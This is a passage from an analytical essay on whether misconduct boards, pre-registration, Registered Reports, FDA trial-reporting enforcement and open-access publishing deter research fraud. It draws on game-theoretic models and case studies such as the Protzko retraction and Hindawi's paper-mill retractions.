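Recorded cases often rise after a reform because people have somewhere to report them. Swedish lawmakers expected about 15 reports a year, but the national board received 46 in its first year, according to Universitetsläraren's *More found guilty of research misconduct*. The board found four researchers guilty that year, then two in 2021, and seven in 2022. Many early reports were not about misconduct, and 11 of the first 25 cases the board completed were outside its remit, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *A review of misconduct in Sweden*.

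According to Uppsala University's *Fewer research misconduct cases but recurrent patterns remain* (2025), reports had fallen to 32 by 2024, but the board found misconduct in 11 of the 42 cases it decided. Fewer reports might mean that researchers were behaving better, or that people had learned which complaints the board would accept. The rise in misconduct findings doesn't show that behaviour got worse.

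These counts are hard to interpret because they depend on the detection rate as well as the amount of fraud. Suppose researchers commit 1,000 frauds a year and 2% are detected, which gives 20 cases. If a new agency cuts fraud by a third and raises detection to 6%, it will record 40 cases. The official figures would show misconduct doubling even though the reform had worked well.

Recorded misconduct can fall when enforcement weakens. In the United States, allegations to ORI fell from 713 in 2024 to 446 in 2025, and its findings of misconduct fell from six to two. Cuts to ORI more plausibly explain the drop in findings than a sudden improvement in researchers' honesty.

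A government could test whether enforcement deters misconduct by repeating the same anonymous survey before and after a reform, or by auditing the raw data behind a random sample of papers from each period. An audit would be better, since a reform that makes cheating riskier may also make people less willing to admit to it in a survey. Sweden and Denmark could have done this when they set up their boards, but neither seems to have published such a comparison.

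## Does pre-registration discourage cheating?

Hearings and bans come after a fake is published. Compulsory pre-registration, the second of Edman274's disincentives, is supposed to act earlier. It lets readers compare the finished paper with the plan its authors filed before seeing the data. Reformers promoted it mainly as a cure for p-hacking, and it does much less to prevent fabrication, the offence in the bank-robbery argument.

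### What a dated plan changes

Suppose a team measures ten independent outcomes to test whether a training course improves memory, and the course does nothing. At the usual 0.05 threshold, the chance that at least one outcome looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the team reports only that outcome, readers see one successful test and have no way to learn about the other nine.

Before collecting data, a team that pre-registers its study writes down its main outcome, the number of participants, the reasons for excluding anyone and the statistical test. It deposits this plan in a registry that dates it and keeps the original version. The chance of a false positive on the main outcome is now 5%. The team can still explore the other nine outcomes, as long as it labels them as exploration. If it presents one of them as the main outcome without disclosing the change, anyone who reads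 the plan can see the switch.

In the inspection game, the plan lowers k, the effort a reader needs to check for p-hacking. A reader who has the plan can check in perhaps an hour, rather than needing the lab's private records. Easier checking was one of the two changes that reduced cheating in Lacetera and Zirulia's model, so the theory favours pre-registration here. A plan may also make researchers feel guiltier about p-hacking. Someone who reports one outcome out of ten can believe that this is how the field works, but that is harder to believe after publicly promising to do something else.

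Pre-registration does not change how much more a positive result is worth than a null one. A researcher whose main outcome shows no effect is just as tempted to cheat, but has fewer ways to do it unnoticed. Pre-registration also does not oblige anyone to publish, so a team can register a plan and never report a null result.

### Cheating with a plan

A researcher who fabricates data can still follow a registered plan perfectly. Stapel, who prepared each supposed study with care, could have registered every one and then invented data to match. The plans would probably have made his papers look more trustworthy. Unlike a registered plan, posted data and tamper records give readers some chance of detecting this kind of fraud.

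Researchers can fake a pre-registration by filing the plan after seeing the results. They can present their findings as predictions, wait a few months and submit the paper. A registry records when the plan was filed but not when the data were collected, so exposing this takes outside evidence, such as dates in the survey software or records of payments to participants. But faking a pre-registration requires an outright lie, which might deter some people who would p-hack without a qualm.

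Another trick is to file several plans and mention only one. In the memory example, the team could register ten plans, each with a different main outcome, and cite whichever one succeeded. That restores the 40% chance of a false positive, while the team can still call the study pre-registered. It works only while the other nine plans stay hidden. AsPredicted, a registry popular with psychologists, keeps a plan private until its authors release it, and the Open Science Framework lets authors delay release for up to four years. Publishing every plan after a fixed period would close most of this loophole with little effort.

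The easiest way to get around pre-registration is to register a vague plan, which may not be dishonest. A plan to test "whether the course improves memory", with no measure or statistical test specified, rules out almost nothing, so researchers can p-hack without departing from it.

### Does stopping p-hacking lead to more fabrication?

If pre-registration blocks p-hacking without reducing the temptation to cheat, some researchers might turn to fabrication, which is worse. Suppose a positive result is worth 8 more to a researcher than the null result she has. The effort, guilt and risk of p-hacking add up to 3, and those of fabrication add up to 6. She p-hacks, for a net gain of 5. If pre-registration raises the total for p-hacking to 9, her best option is to fabricate, for a net gain of 2.

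Gall and Maniadis (2017), in *Evaluating Solutions for the Problem of False Positives*, reach the opposite conclusion because researchers in their model compete for publication. Two researchers have equally interesting results, and a journal has room for one paper. Each can report honestly, commit mild misconduct such as p-hacking, or fabricate. The journal publishes whichever paper looks more striking, so a fabricated paper beats a p-hacked one and a p-hacked paper beats an honest one. If the papers tie, the journal picks one at random.

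Suppose publication is worth 10 and, as before, p-hacking costs 3 and fabrication costs 6. Against an honest rival, the best choice is to p-hack, which wins for certain and nets 7, while honesty brings 5 on average and fabrication 4. Against a p-hacker, the best choice is to fabricate. Against a fabricator, it is to be honest, because cheating would cost more than its expected reward. No pair of fixed choices is therefore stable, and the equilibrium is a mixture. If R is the reward, m the cost of p-hacking and f the cost of fabrication, the share who fabricate is 1 − 2m/R and the share who p-hack is 2f/R − 1. As in Tsebelis's game, each share depends on the other offence's cost. The table applies the model to these numbers.

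| Change | Honest | P-hack | Fabricate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (m = 3, f = 6) | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| P-hacking costs 4 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| P-hacking costs more than 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fabrication costs 7 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Fabrication costs 9 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Making p-hacking harder reduces fabrication in this model, because people fabricate to beat rivals who p-hack. Once nobody p-hacks, an honest paper has an even chance and fabricating is no longer worthwhile. A somewhat heavier penalty for fabrication doesn't change the amount of fabrication but leads more people to p-hack. Gall and Maniadis conclude that reporting rules are more promising than government audits or criminal law, though they accept that these rules can't stop anyone from inventing data.

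The result holds only if fabrication has a high cost for everybody. If its cost falls below 5, half the value of publication, fabrication has a higher payoff than honesty whatever the rival does. The only equilibrium is then for both researchers to fabricate, and raising the cost of p-hacking doesn't change that. The cost of fabrication is probably that low for anyone with few scruples who expects a 2.5% chance of being caught. Gall and Maniadis still favour reporting rules in a version of the model where the cost of misconduct varies between people, but they judge policies by the total amount of misconduct. Somebody who thinks one invented dataset does more harm than several p-hacked ones might prefer the last row of the table to the first.

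The model and the simpler calculation also make different assumptions about journals. In the model, the journal fills its slot with the best paper available, so standards relax when rivals stop cheating. In the simpler calculation, a lone researcher faces an editor who rejects null results however honest the competition is. Pre-registration should do less good in a field with editors like that, and psychology has looked a lot like such a field.

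In the example, raising the reward for publication from 10 to 11 reduces p-hacking from 20% to about 9% but increases fabrication, the worst form of misconduct, from 40% to 45%. Total misconduct falls slightly, contrary to the usual complaint about publish-or-perish.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

The most striking numbers in favour of registration come from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, an American government funder, supported between 1970 and 2012. They checked whether each trial showed a significant benefit on its primary outcome, the measure its investigators treated as the main one. The Publication Plan's *Likelihood of “negative” publications from large NHLBI clinical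 trials has increased* (2015) reports that 17 of 30 trials (57%) showed a benefit before 2000, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) afterwards.

The public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. The obvious explanation for the drop in the success rate is that investigators had been choosing their main outcome after seeing which one worked, and registration stopped them. Kaplan and Irvin report that in 12 of the 25 later trials, patients on the treatment did significantly better on some other heart-related measure. If investigators had been free to call that measure the main outcome, about half of the later trials would have counted as successes, close to the earlier rate.

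According to the conclusions quoted in beSpacific's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Increased over Time*, registration had the strongest association with the decline in positive results of the explanations evaluated. Changes in comparison treatments and industry funding don't easily explain the decline. Both were possible explanations because trials are less likely to show a benefit when they compare a drug with an existing treatment instead of a placebo, and companies that pay for trials may influence the results. Publication bias doesn't explain the decline either, since the BMJ (2015) reported that 88% of the trials were published, though null ones seemed to take slightly longer.

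This is still a comparison of two periods, and a lot else changed between them. Heart patients in 2005 were already taking better drugs than patients in 1980, which left less for a new one to add. Some trials also started before they could be registered. The Women's Health Initiative, a large trial of hormone therapy that the institute funded, published its main results in 2002 but began enrolling women in 1993, years before the registry opened. For trials like that one, registration can at most have fixed the outcomes midway. With only 55 trials, nobody can separate the registry's effect from the effects of other changes over time. Selection of careful authors is an unlikely explanation, though, since the sample includes all the institute's large trials and not only those of volunteers.

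### Plans in economics and psychology

*Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Abel Brodeur, Nikolai Cook and colleagues, 2024) examines how 15,992 test statistics are distributed around the threshold for significance. The statistics come from randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. Honest results should thin out smoothly across the threshold, while p-hacking leaves too few just below it and too many just above.

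Pre-registered studies looked no different from the rest in p-hacking, but those that had also filed a complete pre-analysis plan, which fixes the variables and statistical model in advance, showed significantly less of it. This is consistent with vague plans being the problem, since a registry entry can consist of only a title, a few outcomes and a start date, leaving most of the choices open.

Studies with detailed plans could also show fewer positive results because careful researchers are more likely to write such plans. Suppose half of all researchers are scrupulous and get positive results 40% of the time, and the other half cut corners and get them 90% of the time. If only the scrupulous ones file detailed plans, the studies with plans will show 40% and the others 90%, even if filing a plan changes nobody's behaviour. The American Economic Association has required registration of trials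 submitted to its journals since 2018, so registration reveals little about how careful an author is. Writing a full plan is usually voluntary and takes weeks. Selection therefore weakens the evidence that detailed plans help more than it weakens the evidence that registration alone has no effect.

*Preregistration in practice* (2024), by Olmo van den Akker and colleagues, compared 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not pre-registered. The pre-registered studies had earned a prize or a badge for registering, so any selection of careful researchers should have worked in their favour. They had larger samples and more often calculated in advance how many participants they needed. The researchers also expected them to report fewer positive results and smaller effects, but they did not. The larger samples may have hidden a real improvement, since a bigger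 study is more likely to detect a true effect. Even so, the result gives little support to the idea that pre-registration alone brings the rate of positive results down to a realistic level.

In a cleaner test, a journal or funder would require detailed plans from a random half of its authors. No such experiment seems to exist.

### Does anyone compare the paper with the plan?

Pre-registration deters cheating only if somebody checks the study against its plan. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen et al., 2021) did this for the 27 studies that earned a pre-registration badge in the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. Two had followed their plans exactly. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its departures from the plan and nine disclosed none, although all the papers had passed peer review.

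In a larger study, *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* (2023), van den Akker and colleagues compared 459 pre-registrations with the resulting papers. About half of the studies left out at least one planned hypothesis, more than half added one, and nearly a fifth changed the direction of a prediction. Surprisingly, the added and changed hypotheses were not clearly more likely to be statistically significant than the rest. Many of these changes may come from carelessness or reviewers' demands, and many are harmless. Researchers learn things while running a study, and sticking to a bad plan can be worse than abandoning it openly. But innocent changes make dishonest ones harder to identify, because most papers contain discrepancies.

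Medical trials also often depart from their registered outcomes. In a project called COMPare, Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared the registered and reported outcomes of all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. They judged that 58 had discrepancies serious enough to need a letter to the journal. On average, each trial report included five undisclosed additions to the registered outcomes. The team wrote all 58 letters, and the journals published 23.

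Those letters suggest that the disincentive is weak. The registry had made the discrepancies visible and volunteers had done the checking, but in most cases nobody faced any consequences. In the break-even rule, d had risen but g was still close to zero. Language models may raise d further. RegCheck, a tool by the psychologist Jamie Cummins, uses them to compare registrations with papers, which took Goldacre's team many hours by hand, though the tool can't make an editor print a correction.

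### The Protzko retraction

One paper did draw a heavy penalty for statements about its plan. In November 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour* published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, by John Protzko and colleagues. Four laboratories discovered 16 new effects in total, then tried to replicate their own and one another's. They used large samples, pre-registered the tests and documented their methods openly. About 86% of the replications succeeded, and the effects were nearly as large as in the original studies. This success rate was far higher than in earlier replication projects, and the paper credited the rigorous methods. Its authors included Nosek, who had argued that the incentive for accuracy should compete with the incentive to publish, and Nelson of Data Colada.

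Joe Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, two critics of how reformers present their evidence, examined the project's public files. The paper stated that its analyses were pre-registered. The individual studies were, but Bak-Coleman and Devezer could find no plan for analysing the overall replication rate, which was the headline result. The records also indicated that the project had originally set out to study the tendency of effects to shrink as scientists repeat an experiment. When no such decline appeared, the high replication rate became the main finding.

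The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Its notice listed the false statement about pre-registration, measures and analyses chosen with knowledge of the data, and a misstatement of what the project was designed to test. The authors agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statement about pre-registration, but disputed the other charges. They called that statement a mistake, and nobody has shown that it was deliberate.

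In this case, some of the leading advocates of pre-registration got their own wrong, which suggests that the rules are hard to follow even for people who believe in them. But critics could show what had happened because the original files were public and dated. Without those files, the dispute would have rested on the researchers' memory and the critics' suspicions.

The reason the paper was checked matters most for deterrence. It was prominent, it made a claim about rigour, and its critics already doubted that claim. As in Lacetera and Zirulia's model, scrutiny went to work where exposing a problem was most valuable. An ordinary paper with an ordinary gap between plan and analysis would probably have survived, as 25 of the 27 in Claesen's sample had.

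### Accepting a paper before the results exist

In a Registered Report, researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis for peer review before collecting data. If the plan is good, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers carry out the plan and explain any changes. Once the results are in, reviewers mainly check that these conditions were met. The psychologist Chris Chambers helped launch the format at the journal *Cortex* in 2013, and several hundred journals now offer it.

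The promise of publication removes part of the reward for a positive result, because a null result now earns the same publication. In the earlier example, valuing both results equally cut the gain from faking from 6.6 to 1. In practice, a striking finding still attracts more citations and invitations. If those are worth 2 on the same scale, the gain is 2.4, a little over a third of the original. Pre-registration alone leaves the gain at 6.6 and relies on the risk of exposure to deter faking.

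*An Excess of Positive Results*, by Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021), compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that claimed to test a hypothesis. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

The 96% success rate can't be an honest record of what psychologists tested. Suppose a good study detects a true effect 90% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time. Then 44% positive results would mean that about 46% of the hypotheses were true, which is believable. But no proportion of true hypotheses gives 96%, because the success rate would be only 90% even if every hypothesis were true. Researchers publishing in the ordinary literature must be leaving out failures, turning them into successes, or writing hypotheses after seeing the results.

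Much of the 52-point gap comes from null results that ordinary authors never submit or ordinary journals reject. This involves no cheating in the papers that do appear, so the gap doesn't measure how much misconduct the format prevents. Authors may also choose a Registered Report when they doubt the effect. Of the 71 reports, 41 were replications, often of findings under suspicion, and these succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 50% for original hypotheses. Replications therefore explain only a small part of the gap, but authors' doubts about their own new ideas might explain more. Careful authors may also prefer the format, just as they may prefer detailed plans.

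Registered Reports are better protected than ordinary pre-registered plans against some tricks. Someone who has already collected the data can pretend to propose the study, but reviewers usually ask for changes to the design, and Chambers has pointed out that a study already run can't accommodate them. Filing several plans doesn't help either, because the journal publishes the one it accepted even if it fails. Fabrication is still possible, though. A researcher could get a plan accepted and then avoid the work of running the study by inventing a null result too dull for anyone to check.

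Edman274 predicted that if funders paid for the justification of a project, people would cheat on the justification. Something like that could happen at the first stage, where authors could p-hack or invent promising pilot data to help persuade reviewers. The temptation is smaller than the one the format removes, because reviewers can demand a sample large enough to expose a weak effect, and the authors then have to run the study.

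### When the plan is the law

Psychologists register studies because journals encourage it or because they believe in it, but the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 made registration a legal duty for covered American trials of drugs and devices. Whoever is responsible for such a trial must register it on ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, according to the National Law Review, and generally must post the results within a year of completing it. The act also forbids submitting false or misleading information, according to FDA's enforcement guidance, *Civil Money Penalties Relating to the ClinicalTrials.gov Data Bank* (2020).

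The duty to report goes further than pre-registration in psychology because it requires failures to be made public. It is less useful against outcome-switching, because a company that posts the registered outcome on the government website has met the requirement even if its journal article leads with a more flattering outcome. Someone like Goldacre still has to catch the switch.

The FDA first sends a preliminary letter that describes the possible violation and gives 30 days to fix it. If a review confirms the violation, the agency issues a formal notice of noncompliance, publishes it and allows another 30 days. It generally seeks a fine only after that. eCFR's *Penalty adjustment and table* sets the current maximum at $15,107 for all the violations in one proceeding, plus up to $15,107 for each day a violation continues beyond the 30 days allowed by the notice. A sponsor that ignored a notice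 for a year could owe about $5 million. Injunctions and criminal prosecution are also possible.

The FDA has hardly used these enforcement powers. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* (2026), a law firm article, counts 232 preliminary letters since 2013, eight formal notices and no fines. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of enforcement actions listed the same eight notices, the first from April 2021, and no penalties. Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026) reports that the agency sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026.

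Meanwhile, a large share of results is missing. FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the studies highly likely to fall under the reporting rule had posted no results. The law firm King & Spalding cautions in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) that the agency did not disclose the period it examined. In *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026), TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial reporting, cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5% for the missing share.

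The two figures differ partly because the law is hard to apply. TranspariMED calls it badly written because the FDA has to search each trial's files to determine whether the law covers it. That makes k high for the FDA, the one inspector with the power to punish. It also helps explain why the agency has tended to find violations through trial-site inspections and complaints, and reserves its letters for high-risk trials and repeat offenders.

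The threat of fines is tiny for a sponsor deciding whether to post an embarrassing result. The FDA has issued about two formal notices a year, while more than 3,000 registered trials appear to be overdue. Even if every notice led to a full year of maximum fines, the expected cost would be around $3,400 per overdue trial per year. The actual cost is lower because a sponsor can hide a failed trial until the first letter arrives, then comply without paying a fine. The sponsor may still face embarrassment, but a company worried about its share price might find even a few months' delay worthwhile.

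Yet compliance has probably improved. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined 4,209 trials with results due under the law and found that 41% had reported on time and 36% had not reported at all. The 2026 estimates of missing results are 21.5% and 29.6%. The methods may differ, and older trials have had longer to report, but fines can't explain any improvement because nobody was fined. Funders, university compliance offices and public trackers that name those who are late are more likely causes.

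In March 2026 the FDA tried a cheaper approach than formal letters, emailing more than 2,200 companies and researchers, responsible for over 3,000 trials, to remind them of the law. The agency told the magazine Undark that automated email used its resources better than case-by-case review. Till Bruckner, TranspariMED's founder, expects hundreds of missing results to appear, because similar nudges by European regulators worked well. Christopher Morten, a law professor at New York University who led a petition for enforcement, feared the emails would be "more symbolic than substantive". Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wanted the agency to start fining people.

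Who is right depends on why results are missing. FDA commissioner Marty Makary blamed companies that suppress unfavourable results, and a reminder without a penalty is weak against them. TranspariMED thinks that deliberate concealment is less of a problem at universities, and that researchers there gain nothing for their careers by writing up a treatment that failed. A reminder may be enough for researchers who never got round to writing up their results.

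Modest fines that were sure to be charged would work better for both universities and companies than the present threat. If the FDA charged a one-time fine of $15,107 for every overdue trial, the average late sponsor would pay more than four times what it can now expect to pay, even assuming, generously, that every notice now leads to a year of fines. Universities would notice the bill, and companies could no longer wait for a letter at no charge. But the FDA can't send bills automatically while it has to read each file to learn whether the law applies, so Congress would first have to redefine covered trials so that a computer can check which ones qualify.

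## Does open-access publishing discourage cheating or reward it?

The last of Edman274's three disincentives is open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. The best reason to think they might discourage cheating is that the more people read a fake paper, the more likely someone is to spot it. In The Scientist's *Rising Retraction Rates*, Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, says fraud is easier to find now that more papers are online and software can compare their images and text.

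Somebody still has to pay for publishing, and the most common arrangement gives journals a reason to accept bad papers. McKenna (2026), in *Open Access Policies and Mandates Around the World*, a guide on the publisher MDPI's blog, sorts open access by colour. Gold journals make every paper free and usually bill the author for an article processing charge. Under green open access, authors deposit a copy in a public repository. Diamond journals charge neither readers nor authors. Hybrid journals sell subscriptions but will make a single paper free, usually for a fee.

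### What free access lets a reader check

Paywalls don't stop most of the people best placed to check a paper, because their university libraries subscribe. Paywalls are a bigger obstacle for amateurs, researchers at poorer institutions and anyone who wants to analyze thousands of papers with software.

For *Open Access, Readership, Citations* (2011), Philip Davis arranged for 712 randomly chosen articles in subscription journals to be free and compared them with 2,533 that stayed behind paywalls. Readers downloaded the free articles more often in the first year, but researchers cited them no more often over three years. The extra readers were apparently not researchers who publish in the same field, the people most likely to repeat an experiment.

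Some checks, such as looking for duplicated images or impossible averages, need only the article. Invented data are much harder to spot without the underlying spreadsheet, as Carlisle found with the trials submitted to his journal. Open-access and subscription journals alike can choose whether to require authors to provide their data.

Lacetera and Zirulia's model shows how much this distinction might matter. In the main example, checking a paper costs a reader 2, and one published paper in six is fake. If getting hold of the article accounts for 0.1 of that cost, free access lowers the fake share only to 15.8%, whereas free data that halved the cost would lower it to 8.3%. (Even the small gain assumes that a larger audience doesn't lead each reader to leave the checking to others.)

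Since 31 December 2025, American policy has required researchers with federal grants to put their papers and data in public repositories as soon as a journal publishes the work, according to *Ready to Publish?* (Shaw, 2026). If this deters fabrication, it will probably be mostly because of the data requirement.

### Do journals retract free papers sooner?

If free access exposes fakes, journals should retract free papers sooner, or more often, than paywalled ones. Zheng and Fu (2024), in *A comparative study on characteristics of retracted publications*, analysed 6,005 retractions from 2001 to 2020 and found that gold papers had both the highest retraction rate and the shortest delay before retraction. This seems to support Edman274, but green papers, which are also free to read, had the longest delay of any group, including paywalled papers.

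Gold journals may retract papers faster for reasons other than open access. The comparison isn't decisive, because green retractions more often involved falsification and manipulation, which may take longer to establish. Publishers also often make authors wait before posting a green copy.

Age could also explain part of the difference. Gold journals have grown quickly, so their papers tend to be newer, and if a 2018 paper takes ten years to be retracted, the retraction won't appear in data that end in 2020. Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013), in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, show how large this effect might be. Retracted papers published by 2002 had taken almost 50 months on average to be retracted, while later ones had taken only 24. Journals may have become faster at retracting papers, but Steen and colleagues warn that some recent papers that deserved retraction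 had probably not been detected yet.

Shah, Gul and colleagues (2021), in *Influence of accessibility (open and toll-based) of scholarly publications on retractions*, found the opposite on timing: among papers from 2000 to 2019, journals retracted paywalled work sooner. The odds of retraction were 62% higher for open-access papers, but both rates were tiny (0.028% against 0.017%), and the difference was not significant in 11 of 22 subject areas. In the abstract, they report that open-access papers had 1.21 times the odds of being cited after retraction, with a confidence interval of 1.53 to 1.72. The interval doesn't contain 1.21, so at least one of those figures must be wrong, and the study's numbers call for some caution.

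An earlier study of biomedical papers by Peterson (2013) found no difference in the detection of errors between open-access and paywalled journals. *Yet Another OA Study Comparing Apples and Fruit*, a critical commentary on it, objects that open access is a property of individual articles, not journals, since authors can post free copies of papers from subscription journals. A study that sorts papers by journal will therefore put many free papers in the paywalled group.

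The best evidence for the deterrence claim is a study of biochemistry by Zheng, Fang and Fu (2024), which used statistical methods meant to separate cause from correlation. According to its abstract, reproduced by the bibliography site Digital Scholarship, gold open access shortened the time to retraction but did not clearly reduce citations afterwards. This finding concerns only papers that journals retracted, so it can't show whether free access raises the chance that a fake is detected at all, which is the d in the break-even rule.

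Open-access papers may also keep misleading readers after they are retracted. *Comprehensive analysis of retracted journal articles in the field of veterinary medicine* found that open-access veterinary journals had left 22% of retracted PDFs unmarked, compared with 10% at other journals.

Retraction rates seem to depend far more on the publisher than on whether papers are free to read. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) counted 46,087 retractions and found that Elsevier had retracted about 4 papers in every 10,000 and Hindawi 320. One publisher with a rate like Hindawi's can distort an average. Suppose it produces 5% of open-access papers, and all other journals, open-access or paywalled, retract 5 papers in 10,000. The open-access average is then about 21, four times the paywalled one, even though access has no effect. Hindawi's mass retractions came too late to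 affect the results of Shah and colleagues or Zheng and Fu, but they dominate newer figures. *Retractions in Rheumatology* found that 74 of the field's 105 retractions in 2023 were Hindawi papers.

Hybrid journals would allow a fairer test, because the same editors handle free and paywalled papers. Nobody seems to have run one on retractions.

### What the author's fee rewards

Gold open-access journals that charge authors usually earn a fee only for the papers they accept, although rejections also take up editors' time. Subscription journals earn nothing directly by accepting one more paper. Rawlins (2026), in *Research integrity and open access models*, estimates that publishers collected $41.9 million in charges for papers that journals later retracted. Rawlins blames the link between income and volume, and doesn't conclude that open access as such is more prone to fraud.

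Open-access and subscription publishers differ in how strong their incentive is to publish more papers. Hanson, Gómez Barreiro and colleagues (2024), in *The strain on scientific publishing*, point out that subscription publishers also want more papers, because they use the totals to negotiate prices with libraries.

Authors add to the problem by wanting fast decisions. A hospital doctor who needs a paper before a promotion deadline may be happy to pay for a quick decision if the hospital covers the fee. Honest authors want speed too. In a survey of conservation biologists cited in *Publishing Without Journals* (2026), the median wait for a decision was 14 weeks, against the 6 they thought reasonable. But paper mills want fast decisions most of all, and a journal that competes on speed has less time to look for fakes.

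### Hindawi's special issues

Hindawi, a gold open-access publisher, earned $40 million from author charges in 2020, according to Slaw's *Not a good year for research integrity* (2024). The American publisher Wiley bought it in 2021 for $298 million.

Much of Hindawi's growth came from special issues, which are collections of papers on one theme, often under a guest editor from outside the journal. Guest editors can bring in authors the regular editors would never have reached, but a paper mill that controls or deceives one guest editor can place dozens of papers. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop, who blogs as deevybee, quotes a 2022 statement in which Wiley's chief executive was pleased with Hindawi's "36% article output growth" (2023).

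In *The Hindawi Files. Part 2*, James Heathers, who investigates research fraud and writes as jamesclaims, says that reports showing obvious signs of paper-mill activity in Hindawi journals were publicly available well before the publisher noticed the problem. Hindawi's staff began by examining a single special issue, and in September 2022 the company announced 511 retractions.

Wiley stopped publishing Hindawi special issues in mid-October 2022 and resumed in mid-January 2023. The pause cost it $9 million in revenue in one quarter, according to Retraction Watch's *Wiley paused Hindawi special issues amid quality problems* (2023), and its shares fell 16% in a morning when it disclosed this in March. In April, Wiley said it was retracting about 1,200 more papers and had added new checks, in a statement republished by UKSG (2023), a British association of librarians and publishers. That August,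 Bik looked through some of the retracted papers in Science Integrity Digest's *Hindawi’s mass retraction of “Special Issues” papers* (2023), and thought the guest editors had either not been paying attention or had knowingly ignored the problems.

By December 2023, Hindawi had retracted more than 8,000 papers that year. Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023) reports that this was more than all publishers combined had retracted in any earlier year. Hindawi's owner, Wiley, expected to lose $35 million to $40 million in revenue in the financial year, about as much as Hindawi's entire income from authors in 2020. Wiley had already closed four Hindawi journals, Medical Brief reports, and it now dropped the Hindawi name.

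Wiley's lost revenue was a real penalty, but it may not have been large enough. It came to about $4,400 to $5,000 for each of the 8,000 retracted papers. Suppose a journal charges $2,000 a paper and keeps the money after a retraction. If a paper-mill paper has a one in four chance of retraction, as Reese Richardson and colleagues expected for the papers they suspected, the publisher's expected loss on each fake is at most $1,250, which is less than the fee. On these numbers, a publisher has little financial reason to spend much on keeping fakes out, even if it would never knowingly accept one. The calculation leaves out the cost of the clean-up and the damage to Wiley's other journals, and it treats lost revenue as lost profit, so it could be wrong in either direction.

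Other publishers seem to have noticed. When Springer Nature went public, it listed mass retractions like Wiley's among the risks to its business, according to jamesclaims in *The Hindawi Files. Part 3*.

Free access probably helped expose Hindawi. Anyone could read its papers, and Hindawi let people download the full text of everything it had published, which makes it much easier to search for odd phrases or shared images. Some of its extraordinary retraction rate must be due to that openness. But the fees that paid for free access also gave Hindawi a reason to keep expanding its special issues, which made fake papers easier to publish.

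Whether open access discourages cheating depends on how much it raises the chance of exposure compared with the chance of acceptance. Take a researcher who gains 10 from an undetected fake and loses 90 if exposed. At a 2% chance of exposure, a published fake is worth 8 on average. Suppose open access doubles that chance to 4%, which lowers the average to 6, but also raises the chance that a journal accepts the fake from 30% to 60%. The average return on submitting a fake then rises from 2.4 to 3.6. If the chance of exposure were above 10%, a published fake would bring an average loss, and easier acceptance would not help the cheat. Nothing suggests that free access alone raises the chance of exposure that far.

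### Other publishers that charge authors

Charging authors doesn't have to lead to special issues on Hindawi's scale. Hanson and colleagues compared publishers from 2016 to 2022 by the share of their papers in special issues and their average time from submission to acceptance. The number of papers in the main indexes rose by 47% over that period.

| Publisher | Main income | Papers in special issues, 2022 | Days to acceptance, 2022 | Growth in papers, 2016–2022 |
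|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPI | Author charges | 88% | 37 | +1,080% |
| Frontiers | Author charges | 69% | 72 | +675% |
| Hindawi | Author charges | 62% | 83 | +139% |
| BMC | Author charges | 10% | 162 | +73% |
| PLOS | Author charges | 1% | 198 | −23% |
| Springer | Subscriptions and charges | 3% | 157 | +52% |
| Wiley | Subscriptions and charges | 5% | 145 | +36% |

For-profit BMC and nonprofit PLOS both depend on author charges but look much like the older publishers. Hanson and colleagues conclude that funders and researchers should act against particular publishers and practices rather than a whole business model.

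Acceptance times at MDPI, Frontiers and Hindawi also became more uniform. That is worrying, because a paper that needs a new experiment should take much longer than one that needs a few corrections. Still, these figures measure haste rather than misconduct. Rejection rates are no better a guide to misconduct. Hindawi reported rejecting 74% of submissions in 2022, the highest rate among the publishers with available figures, while paper mills were placing thousands of papers in its journals. Its journals with more special issues did reject fewer papers.

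Special issues are also a problem for publishers that do not depend on author charges. *Tortured phrases* (2021) examined *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, an established Elsevier journal, and found 111 overlapping blocks of ten or more papers with identical submission, revision and acceptance dates. Several of the special issues involved were missing from the journal's list.

### Changing who pays

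Diamond journals charge neither readers nor authors, so the publisher gains nothing from accepting one more paper. They depend on universities, learned societies or volunteers, and it is hard to say how common they are. Delta Think's *What proportion of OA is Diamond OA?* explains that the usual counts rely on a directory that leaves out hybrid journals, so the counts miss many of the papers whose authors paid. There seems to be no study of whether diamond journals publish fewer fakes. They have less reason to be lax, but volunteers may have little time for checking, and a paper mill would not have to pay a fee.

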